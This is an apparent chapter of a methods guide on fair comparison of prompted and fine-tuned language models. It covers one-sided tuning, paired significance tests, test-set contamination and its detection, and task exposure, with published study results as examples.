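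A single badly chosen setting can give one method a large but misleading advantage. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, at a very low learning rate, the LoRA-GA variant scored 64.1% on school mathematics problems and the original LoRA scored 52.8%. Across the full range of learning rates, the original's best score was higher than that of most variants.

The bias can favour either the new method or the old one. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of training algorithms, warns against tuning a new method while leaving the established one on its defaults, and against running a new method with settings that suit the old one. The company's encoder is like the established method in the first case, and its 83% may be well below what it would score at a better learning rate.

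### Medical models and their base models

Developers often make a medical language model by continuing to pretrain a general one on medical text, mostly research articles, and then report that it answers medical questions better. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these gains remain in a fair comparison. It compares ten medical language models and two medical vision-language models, which also take images, with the base models they came from. The two models in each pair have the same architecture and size and differ only in the medical training.

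The comparison with three demonstrations worked as follows.

1. The researchers made 11 prompt formats, which differed in details such as headings, capitals and punctuation, and drew ten sets of demonstrations. Together these gave 110 candidate prompts.
2. For each model separately, a program scored the candidates on up to 500 validation questions and kept the best.
3. Both models answered the same test questions, each with its own prompt.
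4. The program drew a new sample of the same size from the test questions, with replacement, and recorded the difference in accuracy. It repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as a confidence interval.

When prompts had no demonstrations, the researchers searched only over formats. When a medical model's developers had recommended a format, the researchers kept it and searched only over demonstrations. They then compared the models with a paired bootstrap, which keeps the two models' answers to each question together in every resample. The medical model won if the whole interval for its advantage over the other model was above zero, lost if the whole interval was below zero, and tied otherwise.

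| Questions | Demonstrations | Medical model won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 0 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | 3 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | 0 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | 3 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical images | 0 | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Medical images | 3 | 6.3% | 81.3% | 12.5% |

On clinical notes with three demonstrations, the medical models won 8 of 30 comparisons, tied 5 and lost 17. There were few ties partly because the three clinical-note datasets have between 1,422 and 3,458 test questions each, enough to detect small differences. Five of the eight image datasets have only 25 questions each, so nearly every comparison on them is a tie.

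Some of the losses came from badly formatted answers. When the researchers restricted the output to valid option letters, losses in the same row fell from 56.7% to 43.3% and wins rose to 33.3%. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, so chance probably produced a few of the wins and losses. Even allowing for both points, the results don't show that medical training reliably improves a prompted model.

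The medical training did help on medical knowledge once the researchers fine-tuned every language model on each task with LoRA, trying 15 combinations of rank and learning rate. The medical models won 53.8% of those comparisons and lost none, although their average gain was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties. A study that only prompted the models would have missed the gain on medical knowledge.

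### Tuning only the medical model's prompt

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the prompting comparison with two common faults. They tuned the prompt only for the medical model and used the same prompt for its base model, and they counted any higher score as a win, however small the difference. The table shows how often the medical models won when the prompts contained no demonstrations.

| Questions | Separate prompts, significance test | Medical model's prompt, no test |
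|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 9.0% | 74.2% |
| Clinical notes | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| Medical images | 6.3% | 62.5% |

A reader who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that medical training usually helps. But the jump from 9.0% to 74.2% exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Without a significance test there are almost no ties, so two equally good models would each win about half the time, and the fair baseline for the right-hand column is 50%.

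Per-model results make it possible to separate the two faults. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports results from tuning only the medical model's prompt while keeping the significance test. Across seven language models answering medical-knowledge questions with three demonstrations, the medical models' wins rose from 12% to 24% and their losses fell from 38% to 12%. Clinical-Camel went from no wins and 36.4% losses to 54.5% wins and no losses. On one dataset, apart from the choice of demonstrations, the best prompts for Clinical-Camel and its base model differed mainly in how they marked the words "Question" and "Answer".

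Ignoring statistical significance was enough to change the conclusion about LLaVA-Med, one of the vision-language models. With separately tuned prompts and three demonstrations, it won on five of eight datasets by raw accuracy but on only one by the significance test. On a dataset with 25 questions, one extra correct answer gives a lead of four percentage points.

Tuning each model's prompt separately doesn't guarantee that each gets a good prompt. BioMistral beat its base model on 6 of the 13 medical-knowledge datasets when each model had its own prompt, but they tied on all 13 when both used BioMistral's. The base model therefore seems to have done better with a prompt chosen for BioMistral than with the best of its own 110 candidates. Nine of those datasets had only 11 to 33 validation questions, so luck could easily decide which candidate scored highest. The format recommended by BioMistral's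 developers may also have been better than the random ones.

Both models in these pairs take prompts, so the researchers could give one model's prompt to the other. An encoder like the company's takes no prompt, so neglecting it would mean using a default learning rate or training it too briefly. Tuning only one side should still bias the comparison towards that side, but the size of the bias may be quite different. A prompt chosen for another model can suit the base model worse than a plain default would, whereas default training settings are meant to work on many tasks. The significance test works for any two systems, since it needs only a record of which questions each one answered correctly.

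### Leaderboard ranks with favourable prompts

One-sided tuning can also affect public leaderboards. Some embedding models read a short instruction along with each text. The MTEB leaderboard scores these models with one prompt per task, but a model's developer can replace that prompt. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, ran six small open models on 11 tasks with about 40 prompts per task. They ranked the models by Borda count, which gives a model one point on each task for every model it beats.

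The model bge-large ranked fifth with the default prompts. It rose to third when it used its best prompt on each task and the others kept their defaults. However, the gain appears smaller in Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's bootstrap, which resampled the tasks and prompts. There, bge-large's average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9, while the model it had seemed to overtake averaged 3.1. Two smaller models from the same family gained about one place each.

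Any of the six models could rank first when it used its best prompts and the others used their worst. This doesn't happen on leaderboards, because each developer controls only their own prompts. But a researcher who writes all the prompts in a comparison, as the company's analyst does, could favour one model without meaning to.

Differences between prompts matter most when the systems have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of German public-sector tasks, tested 15 models with three versions of each prompt. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between versions, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Models often changed places in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, but the strong and weak groups stayed separate. The company's scores of 84% and 83% are close enough for a better prompt or learning rate to reverse their order.

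### A tuned classifier against one untested prompt

A comparison can also be unfair because the fine-tuned model was tuned more than the prompt. Suppose the analyst tries 15 training configurations for the encoder but writes a single prompt and never looks at the prompted model's answers before the test. If the encoder wins by four points, the reason may be that the prompt didn't define "technical faults". Buckmann and Hill's comparison with GPT-4 is open to this objection, as are several applied studies that tried only one prompt.

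An untested prompt can lower a model's score by many points. In Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's results, the embedding model KaLM scored 0.958 on a task about Amazon reviews with a prompt that stated the distinction it had to make, and 0.808 with "Assign a category to this text:". The BGE models' default prompt was an instruction to produce a representation "for searching relevant passages", even when the task was to judge the sentiment of tweets. Trying a few prompts written for the task would have exposed the mismatch.

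Sometimes the problem is the program that reads the answers. BioMedGPT-LM, another of the medical models, lost all eight zero-shot comparisons on clinical notes because it often refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text. When Jeong and colleagues restricted it to valid option letters, it won half of them. Reading 20 of its replies would have shown the problem. An analyst who reads 20 replies from the prompted model, adds class definitions and tries a few demonstrations has probably fixed the worst faults, even without a prompt optimiser.

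Unequal tuning casts doubt on a result only when the side that received more tuning wins. If an untested prompt beats a carefully tuned classifier, further work on the prompt would probably only widen its lead. The same is true of an encoder on default settings that beats the best of 20 prompts.

### Paired tests of the one-point lead

The company's two systems sorted the same 1,000 messages, so the analyst can compare them message by message. Suppose the results are as follows.

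| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model right | 780 | 60 |
| Prompted model wrong | 50 | 110 |

The 890 messages on which both were right or both were wrong say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 110. If the two models were equally good, each of these messages would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. With *b* = 60 messages that only the prompted model got right and *c* = 50 that only the fine-tuned model got right, the statistic is

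$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{10^2}{110} = 0.91$$

which gives a *p*-value of about 0.34, so the test does not establish the one-point lead.

Published studies use different versions of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts one from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring it, to correct for counts being whole numbers. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, computes the coin-toss probabilities exactly. Both versions give a *p*-value of about 0.39 here. The 0.37 given earlier, for 55 messages against 45, came from the exact version. The choice matters little with 110 disagreements, but the exact version is safer when there are only a few.

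The same counts also give a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy. With *N* test messages, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

This comes to 1.05 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from a lead of about 1 point for the fine-tuned model to a lead of about 3 points for the prompted model. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a lead that the company would care about.

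If the analyst treated the scores as separate samples instead of pairs, the standard error would be 1.66 points. Pairing reduces the error because the models tend to fail on the same hard messages, so the difference between their scores varies less than it would if the scores were independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends that developers report paired differences whenever they compare models. Even with pairing, a test of 1,000 items is still fairly imprecise. In the audit of *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, paired comparisons of prompts on 1,001 documents could resolve differences only to within 1.2 to 2.4 points. If the company's models kept disagreeing on 11% of messages, it would take about 4,200 messages for an observed one-point lead to reach a *p*-value of 0.05.

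A paired bootstrap like Jeong and colleagues' would give almost the same interval for accuracy. It also works for macro-F1, which the program can recompute on every resample, while McNemar's test handles only right and wrong answers. If some customers wrote several messages about the same problem, the program should resample customers instead of messages, or the interval will probably be too narrow.

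These tests also treat the two systems as fixed. Training the encoder again with a different random start would change some of its answers, and the interval from a single run doesn't include that variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows how much this kind of noise can obscure a difference. On a test of 164 questions, one difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero under a paired bootstrap, and 3.5 after averaging each question's results over five consecutive training checkpoints. The analyst could likewise train the encoder five times and average its results on each message.

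A significance test cannot correct for unequal tuning. Clinical-Camel's wins were all significant under the bootstrap test, even though the prompt had been tuned only for that model. With 4,200 messages, the analyst might show with high confidence that a tuned prompt beats an untuned encoder, but that result is of little use to a company that could tune the encoder in an afternoon.

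## Test data in the pretraining corpus

Even with equal tuning and a statistically significant difference, a comparison can mislead if one of the models was trained on test items. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, with or without their answers, in a model's training data. Suppose the company once released 100 of its 1,000 test messages, with their classes, as a public dataset, and the prompted model's developers collected them in a web crawl for training data. The model could then recall those 100 answers, so its test score could overstate its accuracy on next week's messages.

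### Forms of contamination

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of the web corpus C4, describes two main ways test data gets online. Some datasets consist of text that was already online, such as IMDB film reviews, and people upload others once they are finished. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, also found quizzes that reuse benchmark questions, and papers and blog posts that quote them as examples.

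The effect on a comparison depends on what leaked. The last column shows which of the six premises listed earlier each form of leakage violates.

| What leaked | Example from the company's task | Premise it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs only | "I was charged twice in March" on a complaints forum | Test items unseen, but with little effect |
| Test inputs with answers | The same message labelled "billing" | Test items unseen |
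| Paraphrases or translations | "They billed me two times in March", labelled "billing" | Test items unseen, in substance |
| The training split | Other labelled messages from the same inbox | All labels counted; equal practice |
| Annotation guidelines | The rule that a leaking kettle is a return | Equal practice |

Test inputs without answers are usually the mildest form of contamination. In the C4 audit, 11% of SST-2's test phrases appeared word for word in the corpus, but the auditors found no copies with labels from an uploaded dataset. IMDB is riskier because its labels come from the reviewers' star ratings, which a web page may show next to the review.

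In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) compared partial and full leaks by adding translation test sets to the pretraining data of two models. When both the original sentence and its translation leaked, the larger model gained up to 30 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation that runs from 0 to 100. Leaking only one side produced small, inconsistent gains, about the same as on a test set that had not leaked. Questions on the web often come with their answers. Of the test questions whose text Xu and colleagues found almost entirely in a January 2025 crawl, 58% had the answer in the benchmark's own format and 30% had no answer.

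If the training split leaks without the test split, a good score can't come from recalling test items. But the model has seen labelled examples of the task, so it isn't zero-shot. A company whose own labelled messages have never been online shouldn't expect the same benefit. Leaked annotation guidelines add no labels, but they can give the model class definitions that the prompt leaves out. The company can supply its own definitions by putting its guidelines in the prompt.

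### Why the prompted model is usually at greater risk

BERT's developers finished its pretraining in 2018, so its pretraining data can't include a benchmark published later. The large models that people prompt were trained on thousands of times as much text, much of it recent. Xu and colleagues searched for the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, and found none in two older corpora but three in a web crawl from January 2025. Some developers also train on users' conversations, so a researcher who pastes test items into a chatbot may be adding them to future training data.

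Larger models also retain more of their training data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on 7 billion tokens of web text with benchmark questions mixed in. When each leaked question appeared four times, a model with 124 million weights, about the size of the smaller version of BERT, scored 5 points higher on leaked questions than on others, and a model with 1.6 billion weights scored 20 points higher.

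Outsiders usually can't check whether the largest models were trained on test data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the developers of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed their training data. This isn't evidence of contamination, but anyone comparing those models with an encoder has to rely on what the developers say about it.

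### Leakage on the fine-tuned side

Fine-tuned models can also benefit from test data leaked into pretraining. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pretrained BERT on Wikipedia mixed with labelled film-review phrases from SST-5, a five-grade sentiment dataset. They then fine-tuned it on the SST-5 training set and compared its accuracy on leaked and unleaked test phrases.

With 200 copies of the leaked data in 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, accuracy was almost 40 points higher on the leaked phrases. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, the pretrained model was still 15 points better at recalling leaked labels, but the advantage after fine-tuning was less than 1 point. A larger version of BERT kept an advantage of 2 to 4 points in its longest runs. Real encoders are pretrained on billions of words, which probably include far fewer copies of the test data, so a leak is unlikely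 to explain much of their accuracy.

The risk is greater when the fine-tuned model is a modern next-token model. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) added five copies of two test sets, GSM8K and the programming benchmark MBPP, early in a 25-billion-token training run. By the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After both were trained on the benchmarks' training sets, which contained no test items, the contaminated models again scored higher, by more than 2 points in all but one case and by up to about 4 points. The reported intervals leave out variation between training runs, so the consistency across models is better evidence than any single gap.

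Test data in the pretraining corpus matters for comparisons that prompt and fine-tune the same open model. Both versions were pretrained on the same test data, but fine-tuning may bring out memorized answers that a prompt can't, and some of the gain from fine-tuning would then be recall.

Duplicates between the training and test splits, like those in the bug-severity study, are a more direct leak. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all the common benchmarks they examined, and also questions whose text revealed the answer to another question. They filtered out pairs that differed by only a few character edits relative to their length.

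A customer might write "Where is my parcel?" to the company on Monday and "Where is my parcel??" on Tuesday, and a random split could put one message in the training set and the other in the test set. The analyst can prevent this by assigning all of a customer's messages to the same split. Stock phrases from different customers can stay in the test set, since they will keep arriving and a test set without them would be harder than the real inbox. Duplicates also help a prompted model if a program retrieves its demonstrations from the training set.

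### The effect of leaked items on a score

If a fraction *c* of the test items leaked, the observed accuracy is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{observed}} = c\,A_{\text{leaked}} + (1-c)\,A_{\text{clean}}$$

If the prompted model had memorised the company's 100 published messages and classified 82% of the other 900 correctly, its observed accuracy would be 0.10 × 1.00 + 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.838, or about 84%. The leak would add 1.8 points, which is enough to account for the company's entire one-point lead.

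The increase is *c* times the difference between the two accuracies. It is small here because the model would have classified about 82 of the 100 leaked messages correctly anyway. On a hard benchmark where the model gets 40% of clean items right, memorising 10% of the test would add 6 points. If the model remembers only some of the leaked answers, the increase will be smaller.

The formula is exact for any division of the test set, but using it to estimate the effect of a leak requires two assumptions. One is that leaked and clean items are equally hard, but questions that appear all over the web may be easier because they concern well-known facts. The other is that seeing the leaked items doesn't help with the clean ones, and some of the recent experiments described below contradict this.

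### The experiments of Zhou and colleagues

An early experiment with deliberate leaks shows how large the effect can be under extreme conditions. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) further trained four open models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights on increasing amounts of benchmark material, then tested them on 16 benchmarks. The table shows the scores of the largest model, Llama 2 7B, with its average over all 16 in the last column.

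| Leaked material | MMLU | BoolQ | CommonsenseQA | Mean of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 71.7 | 55.7 | 42.3 |
| MMLU's training set | 51.6 | 82.0 | 57.3 | 43.1 |
| All training sets | 52.2 | 88.7 | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| All training sets, with test prompts | 56.0 | 87.9 | 77.2 | 60.2 |
| All of these and the test sets | 96.3 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 89.9 |

The training sets alone, without any test items, raised the mean score by 16.5 points. Checking only for leaked test items would miss this effect.

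The test prompts contained each benchmark's task description and demonstrations, so they are the closest thing in the experiment to leaked guidelines. Adding them raised the mean score by another 1.4 points, though the CommonsenseQA score rose by 7.5 points and the BoolQ score fell slightly. The prompts mostly set the format, so guidelines that define unclear classes might help more.

Zhou and colleagues found that models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on data that included the test sets, beat a clean model with 65 billion on most tasks. But these models trained on the leaked material at the end of their training, with no ordinary text mixed in. In a real corpus, benchmark items are a tiny share of the text, and a model may train on trillions of other tokens after the leaked items. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that leaks during pretraining might have different effects. Their results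 are closer to an upper limit on the effect of leaks in commercial models than to an estimate of it.

### Newer measurements

Later experiments found that models can forget test questions leaked during pretraining. Bordt and colleagues gave OLMo-7B, an open model, four copies of each question from four benchmarks partway through its pretraining. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. In a much smaller model, they found no remaining effect from 144 copies after enough further training on new text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment in a larger run and also found a lot of forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant at the end of training.

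The timing matters as well as the number of copies. In the translation study, test items spread evenly through training inflated the final scores more than the same items in one block. Developers normally shuffle their data, which spreads out any test items in it and makes the larger inflation more likely.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, to models' pretraining data. Up to ten copies had almost no effect on the share of problems solved, while about 100 copies raised it to its ceiling. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers. The models had at most 344 million weights and solved almost none of the problems without a leak, so they could do little except memorise.

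*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found that gains survive rewording in larger models. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with an arbitrary key and four possible values, and set the correct value for each in a private list. A model that hadn't seen the list could only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. For each of two open models, with 7 and 31 billion weights, Singh trained one set of low-rank updates on the answers to half the tasks and another set on the answers to the other half. So for every task, one version of each model had seen the answer and one hadn't.

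Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 on paraphrases. If only 10% of a test leaked, the formula gives an increase of about 0.3 to 1.1 points. These increases depend heavily on the experimental set-up, since the models were trained on each answer record 32 times and Singh applied the updates at 28 to 44% of full strength. The result is better evidence that a leak can raise accuracy on reworded tasks than of how many points a typical leak adds. It probably applies to text classification better than the MATH result does, because the model has to memorize one label instead of a whole solution.

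Some leaks improve a model's performance even on test items that didn't leak. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which are texts that differ in wording from a test item but would teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, another programming benchmark.

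The researchers then fine-tuned models on synthetic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. They mixed the duplicates with other data at the rate at which duplicates occur naturally, about 4 in 10,000 training items. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points, but barely changed when they trained on similar texts that weren't duplicates. However, the natural rate came from other benchmarks, and the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. Each half also had only 125 items.

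The practical effect of leaks on scores is less clear. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) reports that when developers removed documents that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark and trained again, English scores fell slightly and French scores stayed about the same or improved. Bordt and colleagues quote widely differing estimates from two developers. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's results, while Meta estimated that it raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, both multiple-choice tests of common sense.

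Deliberately leaking benchmark data into late training can raise scores less than one might expect. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an open model whose developers trained it on benchmark data mixed with ordinary text. It scored about as well as the best comparable models, but not much better. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on three copies of six reasoning benchmarks and 10,000 clean examples averaged 53.3%. The same model scored 42.5% when fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples instead, and 61.2% with 1.2 million. The leak therefore added about 11 points over the smaller clean dataset, while the larger clean dataset added about 19.

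A few copies of a test set, seen early in a long training run, probably add little to a model's score. Leakage is more worrying when there are many copies, or when copies appear throughout training or in its final stages. Even a weak leak can matter when one model leads another by only one point.

### Detection methods

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and identified eight assumptions behind the methods. Their own experiments and earlier work show that six of the eight can fail.

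The simplest method is to search the training data for the test items. GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 8 to 13 words. Xu and colleagues cut each question into 50-character pieces and called the question dirty if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the corpus. By that standard, 28% of the MMLU questions they sampled were dirty in one large web corpus.

A text search requires access to the training data and assumes that leaked items keep their wording. Spiesberger and colleagues tried published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. A search can also produce false positives. A short customer message such as "Where is my order?" occurs all over the web, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) warns that for tasks with a single input text, such as sentiment analysis, a match is weak evidence that the dataset leaked.

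Membership inference tries to tell from a model's token probabilities whether the model saw a particular text in training, without access to the training data. It assumes that seen texts get higher probabilities. One version uses only the least likely tokens, because an unseen text should contain more tokens with very low probabilities. Fu and colleagues tested such methods on pairs of one seen and one unseen text, measuring how often they rated the seen text as more likely to have been in the training data. Guessing would give 50%. On pretraining data, the averages for the easiest and hardest subjects ranged from 49 to 53%. On one fine-tuning dataset, the best method reached 99%.

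Membership tests, which try to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, can appear to work when they don't. If a test is evaluated on seen texts from one subject and unseen texts from another, it may only be detecting that the model predicts one subject more accurately. These tests also often need token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release.

A tester can check any model for memorised test items by giving it the first half of an item and asking for the rest. An exact continuation of a long, unusual text is strong evidence of a leak, but a failure to continue it is only weak evidence against one, because models usually need to see a text many times before they can reproduce it. A related method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and treat very consistent answers as a sign of memorisation. This method is useless for the company's task, because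 a good classifier should give the same label, such as "billing", every time.

Item-order tests check whether a model assigns unusually high probability to the published order of a benchmark's items. That order is usually arbitrary, so if the model wasn't trained on the file, it should be no more probable than any other. The tester computes the file's probability under the model in the original order and in, for example, 999 random orders. If the original order has the highest probability of all 1,000, the *p*-value is 0.001. The test can give strong evidence about a whole dataset, with a known false-alarm rate, but it requires token probabilities. It fails if the published order isn't arbitrary, for example because the items get harder, and it can miss a leak if the items entered the training data in a different order or through separate web pages.

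Another option is to rewrite the test items and see whether the score falls. This assumes that a memorised answer is tied to the original wording, but Singh's results show that this assumption can fail badly. For the larger model on database tasks, the leak added 10.7 points on the original wording and 10.3 on the paraphrases, so a tester comparing the two scores would have missed nearly all of the effect.

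### Newly written tests: GSM1k

A more reliable check is to write new items that match the old ones in difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) presents GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems made to check GSM8K in this way. Hired writers produced the problems without help from language models, and the problems match the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

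The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers tested this. People who tried to spot the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets.

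Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or none. The largest drops are convincing, but small ones may be due to chance, since a model that is right 80% of the time can differ by about 3 points between two sets of this size by chance alone.

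A drop doesn't prove that the test items leaked. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8K test set tended to have larger drops, which fits memorisation, but the relationship was moderate, and training on many problems written in GSM8K's style could have a similar effect. A strong model that has seen the test might also show no drop, because it could solve the new problems as easily as the ones it remembers. Fu and colleagues also cite Li and Flanigan, who compared models' results on datasets from before and after the models' release. This approach has the same difficulty of matching old and new tasks.

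### Remedies

Keeping a test set private prevents most leaks. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k and promised to release it by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. To test commercial models, they still had to send the problems to the companies that run them. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems, but held back some extra ones in case the companies did. Other researchers can't check the items or labels of a test set while it is private.

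Data from after a model's training cutoff can be public and still be unseen. It may no longer be unseen by newer models with later cutoffs, though, as happened with AIME 2024 within about a year. The cutoff also has to cover every stage of training, since developers often add data after pretraining. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data for Olmo 3's last training stage contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The developers have since fixed this. Newer items may also differ from older ones in subject or difficulty, which makes it hard to compare scores over time. For a company testing a system that sorts messages, this difference is mostly an advantage, because recent messages are closer to those the system will have to sort.

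If neither kind of test is available, developers can report the score on the items that show no overlap with the training data. *HRM-Text* (2026), which presents a small language model, found a possible effect of contamination on DROP, a reading test, when searching for shared runs of 13 tokens but not for runs of 20. It therefore also reported a score of 81.1 on the 5,904 questions with no overlap. Because such searches miss paraphrases, the remaining items may still be contaminated, and outsiders can't calculate this score for a model with undisclosed training data.

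Removing the leaked items can also change the difficulty of the test. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) compares the score without the leaked items to the scores after removing the same number of items at random. This shows whether the drop is larger than expected by chance, but not whether it occurs because the leaked items were easier.

In a comparison of two models, the second model can help to answer that. Suppose the company's results divide as follows.

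| | 100 published messages | Other 900 messages | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 100 correct | 740 correct (82.2%) | 840 |
| Fine-tuned model | 84 correct | 746 correct (82.9%) | 830 |

The encoder's pretraining ended before the company published anything, and the analyst kept the published messages out of its training set. The encoder is about equally accurate on the published messages and the other 900, so the prompted model's perfect score on the published ones is probably due to the leak. The prompted model's entire lead comes from those messages. On the other 900, it is six messages behind the encoder, which is well within chance.

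The company can rule out leaked test data more easily than most benchmark designers, because its inbox is private and receives new messages every day. It already needs fresh labelled messages to score the prompt it chose. If those messages arrived after the prompted model's last training stage, and the provider doesn't train on what customers send it, they can't have been in the model's training data.

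## Practice on the task before the test

The company's messages are new and private, so they can't have leaked into the prompted model's training data, but that data may still have included a similar task. For example, the model's developers could have trained it on 50,000 support messages from other companies, with labels such as "billing" and "refund". Training on data that resembles the test task but does not contain the test items is called task exposure.

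Task exposure, such as practice at sorting support messages, should help a model with all such messages, including new ones. Contamination helps little on new data, because a model that has memorised the answer to one message gains little on next week's messages. The boundary between the two isn't sharp, since a close paraphrase of a test item both gives away an answer and teaches the task.

Researchers also use different names for practice on the task. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, argue that a model is no longer zero-shot on a task once it has trained on examples of that task. Fu and colleagues point out that a task can be contaminated in this sense even if the model never saw the dataset that tests it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and say it is not malpractice.

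### How models get this practice

Much of the practice is deliberate. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining data by testing its effect on benchmark scores. This method favours text that resembles the benchmarks, even if nobody was looking for it.

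Two newer methods select pretraining documents using a benchmark's training or validation examples, without needing its test items. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to rank billions of web documents by how much each should help on chosen benchmarks, using the benchmarks' training examples as the target. *OPUS* (2026) scores each pretraining document by how similar its embedding is to that of the closest validation example. The top-scoring documents, up to 30 million tokens in total, then guide the choice of training data.

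### Is practice unfair?

One answer is that a general-purpose model is supposed to have practised many tasks. A company pays for a model that can already do them, and it doesn't care whether the skill came from general text or from a million practice examples. Developers also have good reason to train models to answer questions, because that is a different activity from predicting the next token. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became normal.

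The other answer is that practice hides which model is better. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems asks whether the reader would prefer a worse student who prepared well for an exam or a better student who prepared less. Someone who plans to train the student further should want the better student.

Both answers seem right, for different claims. When a company is choosing a system, practice on support messages is a real advantage, and correcting for it would make the comparison less useful. But such practice confounds claims about capability. It also undermines the claim that training on the task is unnecessary, because that claim assumes prior practice was equal or disclosed.

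What the model practised matters even for choosing a system. Practice at sorting customer messages should help with the company's inbox, while learning a benchmark's answer format may raise only the benchmark score.

### Li and Flanigan's before-and-after comparison

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from the first GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open models LLaMA and Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets. Of the 192 combinations of model and dataset, 136 used a dataset released before the model's training data was collected, and 56 used a later one. Models were far more likely to beat the majority-class baseline by a statistically significant margin on the earlier datasets, with and without demonstrations.

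Newer datasets could be harder. To check this, Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models and looked at how well fine-tuned models did on the rest. The fine-tuned models' accuracy had no relationship with a dataset's release year (R² = 0.001). This is a reasonable control, but it measures how hard a task is for a model that can learn from labelled examples. Unusual class definitions could be easy to learn from examples but hard to convey in a prompt.

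The researchers also asked the models to write training examples for each task, and treated success as a sign that the model had seen the task in training. There were 51 combinations of a model and a later dataset with no such sign. The model significantly beat the majority baseline in only one of them.

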